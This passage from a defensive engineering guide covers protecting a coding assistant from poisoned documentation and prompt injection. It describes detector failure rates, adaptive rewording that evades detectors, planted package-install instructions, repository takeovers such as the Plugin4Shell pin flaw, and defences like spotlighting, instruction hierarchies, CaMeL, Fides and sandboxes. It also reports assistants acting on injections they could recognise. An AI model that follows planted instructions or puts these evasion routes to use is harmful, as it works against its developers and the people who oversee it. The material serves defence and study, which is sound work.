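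A team also cannot rely on a vendor's overall calibration error, which measures how far a detector's probabilities are from the true frequencies. On one dataset, a version of Meta's detector had an error of 0.06 overall but 0.91 on the attacks alone, because harmless texts dominate the overall figure. In a set of N texts, m attacks that score near zero add at most m/N to the overall error, so five missed attacks among 10,000 documents would add at most 0.0005.

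The detectors did even worse against an attacker who adapts. Biswas used software to reword the attacks without access to the detectors' inner workings, and the miss rate rose close to 100%. Some of the reworded attacks still worked on the models that received them, so the rewording had not made them all harmless.

#### A second language model

A general language model can follow written review rules, explain its verdict and take context into account, but it also tends to flag harmless documents. In the test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5 missed a fifth of the poisoned instruction files and flagged about a third of the harmless ones. Newer models have also produced false positives. In *BrowseSafe++*, GPT-5.5 flagged 19% to 21% of harmless pages, and even the highest-scoring prompted model flagged 14% to 15%.

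The language model that Biswas tried as a judge tended to miss harmlessly worded directions, as the trained detectors did, so a different kind of reviewer won't necessarily make different mistakes. A planted direction can also influence a language model judge, which isn't a risk with a small classifier. The reviewing model should therefore have no tools and should output only a verdict and the lines that caused it. A "safe" verdict from this model should never override a flag from the pattern scanner.

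The assistant can't replace this review by checking documents as it works. Some models in *BrowseSafe++* recognized an injection when asked to look for one, but followed the same injection while doing a task.

For the booking team, the best combination is probably a pattern scanner for names and commands, a trained detector or second model to decide what people read first, and a person to review everything in the high tier. A low detector score can move a page down the queue but shouldn't lower its tier.

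### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that a team scans a knowledge base of 10,000 documents, of which 5 are poisoned. The detector has a recall of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of poisoned documents, and it also flags 2% of clean ones. The expected numbers are:

- true finds: 5 × 0.90 = 4.5
- false alarms: 9,995 × 0.02 ≈ 200

The share of alarms that are real is

4.5 / (4.5 + 199.9) ≈ 2.2%

About 1 alarm in 45 is real, and checking them all at five minutes each takes about 17 hours. A reviewer who has just dismissed forty false alarms may well dismiss the real one too, which would reduce the recall of the whole procedure below 90%.

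The detector looks poor here because poisoned documents are rare. Many benchmarks, including *BrowseSafe++*, don't show this effect because they use equal numbers of attacks and harmless texts. If 5,000 of the 10,000 documents were poisoned, the same detector would find 4,500 of them and raise only 100 false alarms, so 98% of its alarms would be correct.

A false-alarm rate of 2% is also optimistic for some tools. At GPT-5.5's rate on web pages, the team would get about 2,000 false alarms. The trained detector in *BrowseSafe++* would produce between 135 and 740. Rates may differ on the team's own documents, which the team can check with little effort by running the detector on a few hundred pages that people have already read.

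After the first scan, the holding area keeps the number of false alarms manageable. If 200 pages change in a week, a 2% false-alarm rate produces four, which one developer can clear in twenty minutes. For the first scan, the inventory can show where to start. If all five poisoned documents are among the 1,000 that outsiders can edit, scanning only those still finds an expected 4.5 of them with about 20 false alarms, so nearly one alarm in five is real. However, this limited scan would miss any document planted among the other 9,000.

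Removing documents also helps. The third-party collection that worried Bob had about 34 files, and an inspection found them all clean. The agent still stopped loading them automatically and added a check that fails if anyone turns automatic loading back on. A team that never uses a collection can remove it instead of reviewing it.

The detector finds 4.5 of the five documents on average, but its chance of finding all five depends on whether its misses are independent. If they are, the chance is 0.9⁵, or 59%. But one attacker may have written all five documents in a similar style, and a detector that fails to recognize that style could miss every one. A second detector helps only to the extent that it catches documents the first one misses.

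### What review cannot see

The team wants the assistant to follow the maintainers' formatter instruction, but not a stranger's copy of it. A reviewer or detector can't tell the two apart from the text alone, so the review tool should show each document's source and author, and a later check has to verify that both are genuine.

Published results give little evidence of how well detectors catch planted instructions that read like ordinary requests. Biswas excluded such instructions from the test, such as one to recommend a book, reasoning that a detector is arguably right to let them pass. But in a coding project, a polite request to install one more package may be more dangerous than anything else in the document.

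False statements are just as hard to catch. Only someone who knows or tests version 3 of the library will notice that the migration guide's claim about database connections is wrong. Reviewers can't test every claim, but they can ask for evidence when a page says a safety step is no longer necessary.

A document that looks harmless can also lead an assistant to harmful content. A reviewer of an llms.txt file sees an ordinary list of links and names, even if nobody has registered some of those names. In a Mozilla 0DIN demonstration reported by eWeek, the repository looked clean because the assistant fetched the harmful code from elsewhere.

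Approval covers only the text that the reviewer saw. If an approved document links to an outside page, the page's owner can change it the next day, and the change never reaches the holding area because the document itself stays the same. Similarly, a setup page in the wiki may tell readers to use the settings on another page, which someone may then edit. The review tool can list the pages that link to an edited wiki page, so that the reviewer sees what else the edit affects. For outside links, the team can save and review a copy of the target, or remove the link if the assistant doesn't need it.

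## Check where each document came from and whether it has changed

A reviewer's approval protects the project only if the assistant later receives the text the reviewer read. The reviewer also assumed that the author's name was genuine. The team can check both with provenance, verifiable information about who produced a document and whether it has changed since.

### Hashes, signatures, pins and build records

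A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into a number of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same number, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. If d is the approved document and d′ is the one that arrives later, the software accepts d′ only if

H(d′) = H(d)

Writing a different document with the same hash would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, far more than any computer could make. Replacing the stored hash along with the document is much easier, so the team has to store the hashes where people who edit the documents can't change them.

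A digital signature can help show who wrote a document, which a hash can't do. The publisher uses a private key to compute a signature from the document's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature means someone with the private key signed exactly this text. Readers still have to find out whose key it is. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, links each signature to an account. The signer logs in, Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts for minutes, and a public log records the signature. The account's owner can search that log for signatures someone else made using the account.

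Pinning means choosing one reviewed version and refusing all others. The most reliable pin is a hash. Developers also pin to names such as "v3.0", but a project's owner can later attach the same name to different files. GitHub accepts both in its plugin catalogues for Copilot, its coding assistant. For installs that are "immune to force-pushes or tag/branch moves", which are ways of putting new code under an old name, GitHub's documentation recommends the 40-character hash of a commit (a saved state of the project). Pinning is optional, and many plugins are unpinned. Red Hat (2026) warns that anyone who reinstalls an unpinned plugin gets whatever is on the project's default branch, its main line of development, at that moment.

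Many documentation sites generate their pages from source text. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a build record that names the source, the build system and the hash of the result. If the record is signed, a reader can use it to check that a page came from the maintainers' repository and not from someone who broke into the web server.

Genuine documents can also be out of date. An attacker who can't forge a signature may still be able to deliver last year's guide, whose signature remains valid. The Update Framework (TUF) addresses this with signed lists of current versions. Each list has a version number and an expiry date, and the software rejects a list that has expired or is older than one it has already seen.

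Engineers designed Sigstore, SLSA and TUF mainly for software releases, but hashes and signatures work on any file. However, a document index splits files into chunks. The maintainers signed the complete migration guide, so nobody can check their signature against a single chunk. The team therefore needs its own record linking each chunk to the signed file.

### Following the migration guide through the index

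Suppose that the booking team decides to index a copy of the migration guide. The pipeline downloads it from the maintainers' repository, checks the signature, and saves the original file. It then cleans the text and splits it into 12 chunks, with the formatter line in chunk 7. The record for that chunk might be:

| Field | Value | Where the pipeline gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The maintainers' repository, at one exact commit | The address and commit it downloaded |
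| Author | The library's maintainers, valid signature | The signature check |
| Retrieval time | 1 December 2026, 02:00 | Its own clock |
| Hash of the original file | 64 hexadecimal digits | Computed from the download |
| Position | Chunk 7 of 12 | The splitting step |
| Hash of the chunk | 64 hexadecimal digits | Computed from the cleaned text |
| Approval | Two developers, 2 December 2026 | The review tool |

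None of these values comes from the guide's own header, because an author can write anything there. If the maintainers didn't sign the guide, the author field should contain "unverified" and the account that published the guide. For a wiki page, the pipeline can use the wiki's record of who saved each edit. If a language model adds a summary to a chunk, the summary needs a separate record that names the model as its author.

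When the two developers approve the guide, the review tool signs all 12 records. The signing key stays in that tool, so someone who can write to the vector database can't replace a chunk and create a valid record for the new text. The signature should also cover the chunk's vector, since a wrong vector can make the search return the chunk for unrelated requests.

A developer then asks the assistant to migrate the project, and the search returns chunk 7. Before adding the chunk to the prompt, the software recomputes the text's hash, compares it with the record, verifies the record's signature and confirms that the approval is still valid. If any check fails, the software leaves the chunk out and alerts the team. Checking ten chunks takes a few milliseconds at most, which is negligible next to the model's response time.

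On 9 December, the maintainers add a sentence to the guide. The nightly download has a new hash, so the pipeline sends it to the holding area and keeps serving the approved version. The review tool should find the edit by comparing the two full texts instead of the chunk hashes. With fixed-size windows, a sentence added in chunk 3 moves the boundaries of every later chunk, so chunks 3 to 12 would all look changed.

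The team can test the final check by changing one character of a stored chunk in a copy of the index and making a request that retrieves that chunk. If the altered chunk reaches the model, the pipeline is recording hashes but not checking retrieved chunks against them.

### Unchanged, genuine and safe

A hash can show that a document is unchanged, and a signature can show that it came from the holder of a particular key. Neither shows that the document is safe to follow. If a maintainers' guide wrongly states that version 3 closes database connections automatically, it still passes both checks. An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account, or a maintainer who turns malicious, can also sign a poisoned guide that passes both.

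Marketplaces that verify publishers have the same limitation. After disabling 15 compromised plugins, the programming-tool maker JetBrains explained in a notice that its Verified Vendor badge confirms that a publisher's profile is authentic. Users can learn from the badge whom to hold responsible, but the publisher's next update may still be harmful.

An address is weaker evidence of identity than a signature because it can pass to someone else. According to *Plugin4Shell*, a September 2026 report by the security company AIR, takeovers of the repositories behind 925 skills affected 134,000 agents. (A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an assistant loads for a certain kind of task.) Users kept downloading from the same addresses, which someone else now controlled. The booking team should therefore record the account or key behind each source and treat a source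 whose owner changes as a new one, with its own inventory row and a full review.

Signatures still help if a poisoned document gets through. They narrow down who could have published it, and the team can find every other document signed from the same account and review those again.

### Context Hub's "official" label

Each document in Context Hub, the volunteer documentation collection, has a header field that labels its source as "official", "maintainer" or "community". A company can configure the tool to give its assistants only documents with certain labels, which seems a sensible way to keep out strangers' text.

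At the time of the audit in *"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*, contributors labeled their own documents, so a company that accepted only "official" ones relied on contributors to be honest and on maintainers to notice false labels. This filter may have been worse than none if it led people to read the accepted documents less carefully.

Shmueli recommends replacing the label with cryptographic proof that the contributor controls the relevant web domain. For example, a payment company could publish a public key on its website and sign its guide with the matching private key. Context Hub would add the "official" label only after checking the signature. This would take companies some extra work, so many useful guides would probably keep the "community" label.

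Copilot plugin authors also enter their own names, email addresses and websites as free text in the plugin manifest, and GitHub lists no manifest field for a hash or signature. A pipeline that collects these files can keep the author details for people to read, but should ignore them when deciding what the assistant may receive.

### Plugin4Shell: pinned but never checked

Plugins for coding assistants can include programs, skills and connections to MCP servers, so a changed plugin can affect both what the model reads and what the computer runs. To protect users from unwanted changes, a marketplace can pin each plugin to the hash of a reviewed commit. On 17 September 2026, AIR reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI (Google's assistant for the terminal) did not enforce these pins properly.

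The assistants requested the pinned commit from Git, the version-control software, but did not check which commit they received. Git can resolve one name in more than one way, so whoever controlled the plugin's repository could deliver different code. The assistants then installed that code and reported it as the reviewed version. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that the fix is one line that looks up the commit after the download and stops unless it matches the pin.

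Users didn't have to do anything for the attack to work. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default (Trent, 2026, *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*), so an update could replace a harmless plugin a developer had installed months earlier.

AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September:

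| Assistant | Status on 27 September 2026 | Vendor's public record |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Release notes don't mention the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0, which AIR verified on 12 August | Changelog lists the new check |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | No changelog entry about such a check |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google is retiring it for most users |

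A team could easily have missed the Claude Code fix. The release notes describe nine other changes, and as of 18 September the flaw had no entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A company that updates only when a scanner reports a known flaw would not have been prompted to install it. The booking team can instead block versions older than 2.1.179 and 0.146.0. Anyone using Copilot should look for a later fix. Until they find one, they can install plugins from a reviewed local copy, so the outside repository's owner can't substitute code.

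AIR argues convincingly that marketplaces can't fully solve the problem because the assistant, not the marketplace, resolves the pin. The fixes in Claude Code and Codex support its main finding. AIR's description of the scale calls for more caution, partly because the company sells a plugin marketplace and a filter, which it says the flaw didn't affect. Its figure of "millions of agents" also counts assistants with the flaw, but an attacker could reach only those that had installed a plugin from a repository the attacker controlled. AIR calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, but ContextCrush, which Upstash fixed in February, had already shown that attackers could reach assistants through a trusted distribution service.

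A document index can fail in the same way if the pipeline requests version 3.0 of a guide and records "version 3.0" without checking what arrived. The record then describes only the request. The pipeline has to compute the hash from the text it received.

### Live pages and reviewed snapshots

When an assistant fetches a page live, it gets the current text, but the page may have changed since anyone reviewed it. A reviewed snapshot stays the same while the original moves on. Suppose that a page changes at random, once every T days on average. The chance that it has changed at least once in the a days since its review is

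1 − e^(−a/T)

If a page changes every 30 days on average, the chance that it has changed since its last review is about 21% after a week and 95% after 90 days. This is the chance that the assistant reads outdated text if it uses a snapshot, or unreviewed text if it fetches the page live. Reviewing the page more often reduces both risks, although many changes are only corrected typos.

The team can combine the two methods. The software fetches the live page and compares its hash with the approved version's. If the hashes match, the assistant gets the page. Otherwise, it gets the approved snapshot with a note that a newer version exists, and the new text goes to review. The software should hash the extracted text rather than the page's code, since dates and advertisements can change the code on every visit.

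Comparing hashes doesn't work for a service that assembles a new answer for each query, because there is no fixed document to approve. New tickets and error reports have no approved version to compare with either.

Some marketplaces already review a plugin again when it changes. Awesome Copilot, a collection of plugins for GitHub's assistant, asks contributors to point to a fixed version of their plugin. A contributor who changes the plugin must submit the new version separately, under the process described in *Supporting a wider range of external plugins*. This rule slows urgent fixes as well as unwanted changes, so a team that adopts it needs someone who can review a security fix the same day.

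Software can also help find old snapshots. One unofficial client for Context Hub lets a developer pin documentation to a particular version of a library (*chub-cli 0.1.7*) and compare the pinned versions with the libraries installed in the project (*chub-cli 0.1.10*). However, an option that updates outdated pins automatically could bring in text that nobody on the team has read. The library's version also doesn't identify the exact text, because Context Hub's documents have a separate revision number. A contributor can rewrite the guide to version 4.0 of a library without changing the "4.0", so the team should also store a hash of the text.

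A snapshot can become dangerous without changing. Researchers may find a serious flaw in a package that a guide recommends, but the guide's hash and signature will remain valid. The booking team could borrow the idea of expiry dates from TUF and let each approval lapse after 90 days. It could also withdraw a page immediately when someone reports a problem with it. The team would keep the reviewed snapshot of the version 3 guide until the migration is finished, then remove it from the index. It would keep the live documentation service for looking up facts, but change the service's inventory entry under "instructions" to "no".

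## Keep retrieved text from being treated as a command

The pipeline's records can show that a chunk of the migration guide came from the library's maintainers and that two developers approved it, but the model still receives the chunk as tokens in the same sequence as everything else. To make the text's authority affect what the assistant does, the team can mark the text in the prompt, use a model trained to rank its inputs, or use software outside the model to control what the text may influence.

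Suppose the migration guide tells readers to install a new package for handling dates, which the booking project has never used. The same line could come from the maintainers, because the migration needs the package, or from someone who took over a maintainer's account, in which case the package may contain an attacker's code.

### Marking the text

In 2024, Hines and colleagues at Microsoft described a set of marking methods called spotlighting. The software marks retrieved text, and the system prompt tells the model not to follow instructions in marked text. The software can put delimiters around the text, insert a special character between words, or encode the whole text so it no longer resembles ordinary language.

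Delimiters mark only the start and end of the retrieved text, and a document can contain a copy of them. Inserting a marker character between words marks the text throughout, but it replaces the spacing, which is part of Python's syntax. Encoding the text works only if the model decodes it reliably, and a decoding mistake could end up in code copied from the document.

Marking identifies which words came from a document, but the model may ignore the marks. In Tenet's test, assistants acted on planted error reports even when prompted to ignore untrusted data, and Zhu and colleagues found that security rules in the prompt raised warnings without significantly reducing successful attacks. Marking takes little effort, so it is still worth using, but it doesn't solve the date package problem. A model that follows the system prompt will skip the package even when the migration needs it, and there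 is still a risk that a model will ignore the prompt and install a malicious package.

### Training the model to rank its inputs

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an instruction hierarchy, in which the system message outranks the user and the user outranks text from tools. They trained a model on examples of conflicting instructions so that it learned to follow the higher-ranked one. Codex's roles, described earlier, follow the same idea.

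StruQ and SecAlign both train a model to ignore instructions that appear in data. StruQ puts the user's instructions and the data in separate fields marked by reserved separators, and software deletes any copies of those separators from the data. StruQ then fine-tunes the model on examples in which the data contains an instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, making it more likely to give the answer that does what the user asked and less likely to give the one that obeys the planted text.

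This training can work well on familiar kinds of task. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested Meta SecAlign, a model trained by the second method, on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Under attack, the model completed about 80% of the tasks, and the attack success rate was 1.9%. On AgentDyn's own tasks, which require the model to adapt more as it works, it completed 53.4%, and the attack success rate was more than four times as high. GPT-4o without a defence completed around 50% on both benchmarks, so the new tasks aren't harder for every model.

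A hierarchy helps most when an instruction in a document conflicts with the user's wishes. If the guide contained a line about changing the developer's login settings, a well-trained model should ignore it. But the line about the date package doesn't conflict with the developer's request, which was to migrate according to the guide.

Stricter training that teaches the model to ignore every instruction in a document may not keep the package out either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can still enter a tool call as an argument when the agent follows no outside instruction. Here, the model could decide on its own that version 3 needs a date package and take the package's name from the guide.

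### Deciding outside the model

#### A plan made before reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* in 2025, builds on Simon Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models. It works as follows:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no retrieved text, and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
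2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs information from untrusted text, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools. That model returns a value, such as a name or a date.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the labels on the arguments and allows or denies the call.

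For the migration, part of the plan might be:

```
guide   = read_document("migration guide")
package = ask_quarantined_model("Which new package is required?", guide)
install(package)
```

A poisoned guide can change the value of `package`, but it can't add a fourth line to the program. The team's policy for `install` might require the name to come from the developer or from a list of approved packages. A name from the guide fails that check, so the interpreter stops and lets the developer decide whether to install the package. A genuine package's name also fails if it comes from the guide, because the label records where the name came from, not whether the package is safe.

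CaMeL checks each call when it is about to happen. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, add a check of the whole plan before it starts. Their software converts the program into a map of every path it could take and tests rules such as

AG(install ⇒ package_trusted)

AG means "at every point on every path", so whenever the plan installs a package, its name must come from a trusted source. A plan that breaks this rule goes back to the model for repair before any tool runs. The same method can enforce an order of steps, such as running the tests before committing.

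Systems that plan first complete far fewer tasks. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, without attacks, it completed 49. In 17 other tasks, both CaMeL and their extension of it blocked a harmless plan, and in 22 both ran a plan that didn't do what the user wanted. In *Twin Agent* (2026), Hu, Jacob and colleagues tested CaMeL with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without a defence, 41.5% of attacks succeeded and the model completed 61.9% of tasks. With CaMeL, no attacks succeeded, but it completed only 30.9% of tasks. To save computing time, they allowed three attempts at a plan instead of ten. This explains part of the loss, since the original CaMeL paper reported a completion rate of about 35%.

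*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, likewise found that CaMeL was the most effective defence overall and reduced task completion the most on four of five models. A stronger planning model should complete some of the failed tasks, but not those that the policy blocks.

#### Labels that spread

Information-flow control keeps the ordinary agent loop and needs no plan in advance. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a system called Fides that attaches two labels to every piece of data. An integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. Anything derived from several inputs gets the join of their labels, written ⊔:

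trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

For confidentiality, the join keeps only the readers who may read every input. If Ana, Ben and Chloe may read one file and Ben, Chloe and Dev may read another, only Ben and Chloe may read a summary of both.

Before each tool call, software checks the labels against a policy. The policy may allow a consequential action, such as installing a package, only if everything that influenced it is trusted. It may allow data to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read it.

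In the ordinary loop, this rule means that once the guide is in the context, everything the model writes afterwards counts as untrusted, and the software blocks every consequential action for the rest of the session. Fides avoids this by storing the guide in a variable and showing the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool, or have a quarantined model answer a question about its contents in a fixed format.

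The format limits how much an attacker can convey. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits. If the booking team has eight approved packages, the assistant can ask which of them the guide requires, and the answer carries at most 3 bits. A poisoned guide could make the assistant choose the wrong approved package, but it couldn't introduce a ninth. The new date package isn't on the list, so a developer has to add it before the assistant can choose it.

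On AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary GPT-4o agent and none against Fides with its policies on. With the policies off, 21 attacks succeeded against Fides, because nothing then prevented the model from opening a variable and acting on its contents. Without attacks, the agents completed these shares of the tasks:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent, policies on | Fides, policies on |
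|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Fides's full protection reduced the average task completion rate across the four environments from about 84% to 50%. That rate was still 8 percentage points higher than the ordinary agent's under the same kind of policies, and this advantage doubled with o1, a stronger reasoning model at the time.

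No attacks succeeded, but that result depends on correct labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could arrive through a field wrongly marked as trusted. A real team has to assign labels without knowing where an attack will come from. Its inventory is a good starting point, because any source marked "no" under instructions should be labeled untrusted.

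### Why coding is hard to separate

Several of the banking tasks that Fides blocked asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. The researchers count these failures as intended, because the policy exists to prevent that. But a coding assistant does the same kind of task when it follows the migration guide or build instructions, or fixes the fault described in a ticket.

The plan also depends on what the assistant reads. In Anthropic's example of failing tests, the model couldn't know which file to edit until it saw the failures. A plan written beforehand would have to cover every possible failure or leave the decision to a model that has read the output. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, finds that most can't support tasks like this, such as those in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub bug reports.

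In a test of GPT-5.2 on 232 SWE-bench tasks, Hu and colleagues treated the bug report as untrusted and gave it to a model without tools, which could pass nothing to the model that edited the code. No attack succeeded, but the assistant fixed none of the bugs, compared with 61.2% without the separation.

### Looser designs tested on coding

In 2026, researchers tested several compromises that let some untrusted information through and limit what it can do.

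*Twin Agent*, a design by Hu and colleagues, limits the length of messages sent to the model that has the tools. Another model reads the bug report and sends it hints of up to 100 characters, and a detector checks each hint for injections. This works if short messages rarely persuade a strong model to abandon its task. However, a package name is much shorter than 100 characters, and recommending one doesn't require the model to abandon its task. In the SWE-bench test, the model with the tools also read the project's files directly, so the limit gave no protection against text planted there.

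*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, which fixes a coding assistant's permissions before the assistant reads anything written by outsiders. A model receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It proposes which files the task will need to change and which commands it will need to run, and ordinary software then freezes that list. Several agents with different permissions do the work. One can run the tests but not edit code, so if someone plants an instruction to edit code in the test output, the agent that reads it can't carry it out.

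Dependency migrations are awkward for CapScope because it sets permissions before anyone has read the migration guide. Permission to install any package would also allow the attacker's package, but without that permission the assistant has to ask the developer. CapScope supports such requests, but Bouras and colleagues turned them off in their experiments, and none of their five small repair tasks was a migration.

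FLOWSH extends information-flow control to the terminal, where a command as short as "run the tests" can open hundreds of files. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, therefore have software watch which files a command opens and which servers it contacts. The command's label is

label(context) ⊔ labels of the files opened ⊔ labels of the servers contacted

and any values passed to the command from variables add their labels too. FLOWSH holds file changes in a temporary layer until the command has finished and passed the policy check. It checks network requests before they leave, because nobody can take them back. Each changed file keeps its label, so text that an assistant saves today still counts as untrusted when another session reads it next week.

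In the researchers' tests, an assistant that had read untrusted text could still write to the task's folder and, if it had read nothing confidential, contact any server. Under that policy, an assistant working on a public project could download the date package into the project folder without approval. On the booking team's private code, the download would need approval because the request might carry some of that code to an outside server. A team that wants a developer to approve every new package has to add that rule itself, for example by protecting the project's list of required packages and the folder that holds them.

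| Design | Coding tasks completed with it | Completed without it | Attacks that succeeded with it | Succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin Agent | 62.5% | 61.2% | 0% fixed, 4.7% adaptive | 97.0% fixed |
| CapScope | 68 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 3 of 75 | 47 of 75 |
| FLOWSH, no approvals | 165 of 267 | 208 of 267 | 0 of 40 | 51 of 51 |

The designs can't be ranked from these rows because the models, tasks and attacks differ. Twin Agent didn't reduce the number of completed tasks, but it offers no formal guarantee, and an automated attacker with knowledge of the design succeeded in 11 of 232 runs. All three successful attacks on CapScope came through AGENTS.md. CapScope also took more than twice as long per run on average (316 seconds against 145), partly because the model kept retrying actions the software had blocked. Even so, it was far better at blocking attacks than a single task-specific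 permission list shared by all the agents, under which 33 of 75 attacks succeeded.

All forty attacks in the FLOWSH test failed. The test was stricter than most because the researchers let the attacker choose everything the model, GPT-6.2 Sol, wrote after reading the planted text, so the result doesn't depend on the model resisting the attack. Without that condition, forty failures would normally be weak evidence, since they rule out only success rates above about 7%.

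FLOWSH's attack figures come from tasks involving email, GitHub issues and similar material, while its coding figures come from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of terminal work without attacks. On Terminal-Bench, the researchers also labelled all the original project files as trusted, which is a generous assumption for a repository cloned from a stranger.

The booking team's work often combines outsiders' text with private code, which was the hardest combination for FLOWSH. With no one to approve requests, the assistant completed 6 of the 27 runs that involved both untrusted and confidential data, and all 24 of the other runs in that set.

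Approvals recover many of these tasks. With a simulated approver who never made a mistake, completion of the email and GitHub tasks rose from 58.8% to 88.2%. On Terminal-Bench, FLOWSH required 0.4 approvals per completed task, compared with 9.7 for a setup that required approval for every action it couldn't guarantee was safe. Real approvers do make mistakes. According to Anthropic, users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Fewer requests should help, but Kim and colleagues haven't yet tested whether people make better decisions with FLOWSH.

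### Whether training can be enough

Much of the case for training is that it doesn't interfere with the assistant's work. A trained model can follow a guide through twenty steps that nobody predicted and still ignore a planted instruction, and the team has no labels or policies to maintain. The low success rates of fixed attacks in Anthropic's system cards suggest that models are also getting harder to fool. Hu and colleagues, who favour separation, observe that successful attacks on the strongest models now tend to need long texts. If success rates keep falling, planted documents could become a smaller risk than the assistant's ordinary mistakes.

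Researchers who want limits enforced outside the model object that a low attack success rate doesn't guarantee security. Costa and colleagues classify spotlighting, the instruction hierarchy, StruQ and SecAlign as heuristics that can't provide such a guarantee. Liu and colleagues call the root cause "architectural, not behavioral", because trusted and untrusted text reach the model in one stream. Anthropic's own tests partly support the objection, because models with low attack success rates on fixed attacks did much worse against a stronger adaptive attacker.

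But the guarantees hold only if the labels are right, the policy covers the harmful action and the software has no bugs. They don't cover actions that the policy allows, such as writing flawed code in the project folder. *AutoDojo* also found attacks that defeat designs of this type, and these were generally more successful against designs that rely on another model's judgement while running. There is also no agreed formal definition of separating instructions from data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists finding one as an open research question, along with whether it is practical to build a model that provably keeps the two apart.

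Large companies have worked on both approaches. OpenAI's researchers proposed the instruction hierarchy, and Anthropic reports how well its trained models resist injections. Codex and Claude Code also limit the model from outside with approval requests and sandboxes. CaMeL came from Google DeepMind, and Fides from Microsoft. The practical disagreement is about which actions a company can leave to a model that is nearly always right.

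For the date package, the evidence favours a check outside the model. Installing a package is a single event that software can recognize, a mistake can be serious, and a developer can look up the package's publisher in a few minutes. The booking team can let the assistant read the guide, edit the code and run the formatter without interruption, and require approval only when it tries to add a package that isn't on the approved list. At night, when nobody can answer, the job should write the package's name in its proposed change and stop.

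The team can't write such a precise rule for the code itself. An assistant that has read a false statement about database connections will use ordinary edits to delete the lines that close them, and all of these designs must allow ordinary edits for the migration to succeed.

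## Sandbox the assistant and limit its access

A poisoned document may eventually get past the other controls. In the earlier scanning example, the detector had a 59% chance of finding all five poisoned documents, so at least one would stay in the index about 41% of the time. The booking team should therefore assume that its assistant will at some point follow a poisoned document, and work out what it could then access.

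Without limits, the assistant could reach whatever the developer can: every project on the laptop, saved passwords and keys, the company's internal servers and the internet. The migration needs only one project folder, the test command and a few downloads. Giving a program only the access its job requires is called least privilege. The team can enforce it with a sandbox, a boundary on the files, network addresses and credentials a program can reach. Because software outside the model enforces the boundary, it still holds after the model has followed a malicious instruction in a document.

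### How the limits work

The operating system checks each attempt to open or change a file. The team might let commands write only to the project folder and a temporary folder. Any program a command starts gets the same limits. Reading needs a separate limit, since a command that can't change a key file may still be able to copy its contents.

The sandbox removes the command's direct network connection and sends its traffic through a proxy, a program that checks each address against an approved list. In Claude Code, the proxy normally checks the server's name but not the encrypted contents, so the team has to trust everyone who can receive data at an approved address. Anthropic warns that approving a broad address such as github.com can let private data out, because anyone can have an account there. It is safer to approve a package server that the team's own company runs.

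A sandbox needs both file and network limits. Without network limits, an assistant that has followed instructions in a poisoned document could send out any keys it can read, and without file limits, it could alter system files to gain wider access.

Credentials are safest outside the session. If a command needs a password to use a service, the proxy can hold the password. In Claude Code's version, the command receives a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real password only in requests to servers the developer has chosen. The assistant then can't reveal the password, but it can still use the service, so the account behind the password should have few permissions.

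Short-lived tokens are credentials that expire quickly, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen one. A thief has at most an hour with a one-hour token, compared with up to 90 days with a 90-day token. But an automated attack may need only seconds, so the token's permissions matter more than its lifetime. If the nightly job's token can only read one repository and propose changes to it, a thief can't deploy anything with it.

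A sandbox around commands doesn't cover the whole assistant. In Claude Code, the built-in file and web tools, local MCP servers and hooks (programs that run automatically at set points) run outside it. To put everything behind one boundary, Anthropic suggests running the entire assistant in a container or virtual machine. A virtual machine isolates the assistant from the host more strongly because it has its own operating system, while a container shares the host's kernel.

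A container protects only what the team leaves outside it. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if Codex runs in a container without its own sandbox, a malicious project can send out anything in the container, including the Codex login. A developer who gives the container access to the home folder loses most of this protection. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends separate environments for users or jobs that must not share data. The booking team could run the nightly job on its own virtual machine, away from the developers' laptops.

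### What three products limit by default

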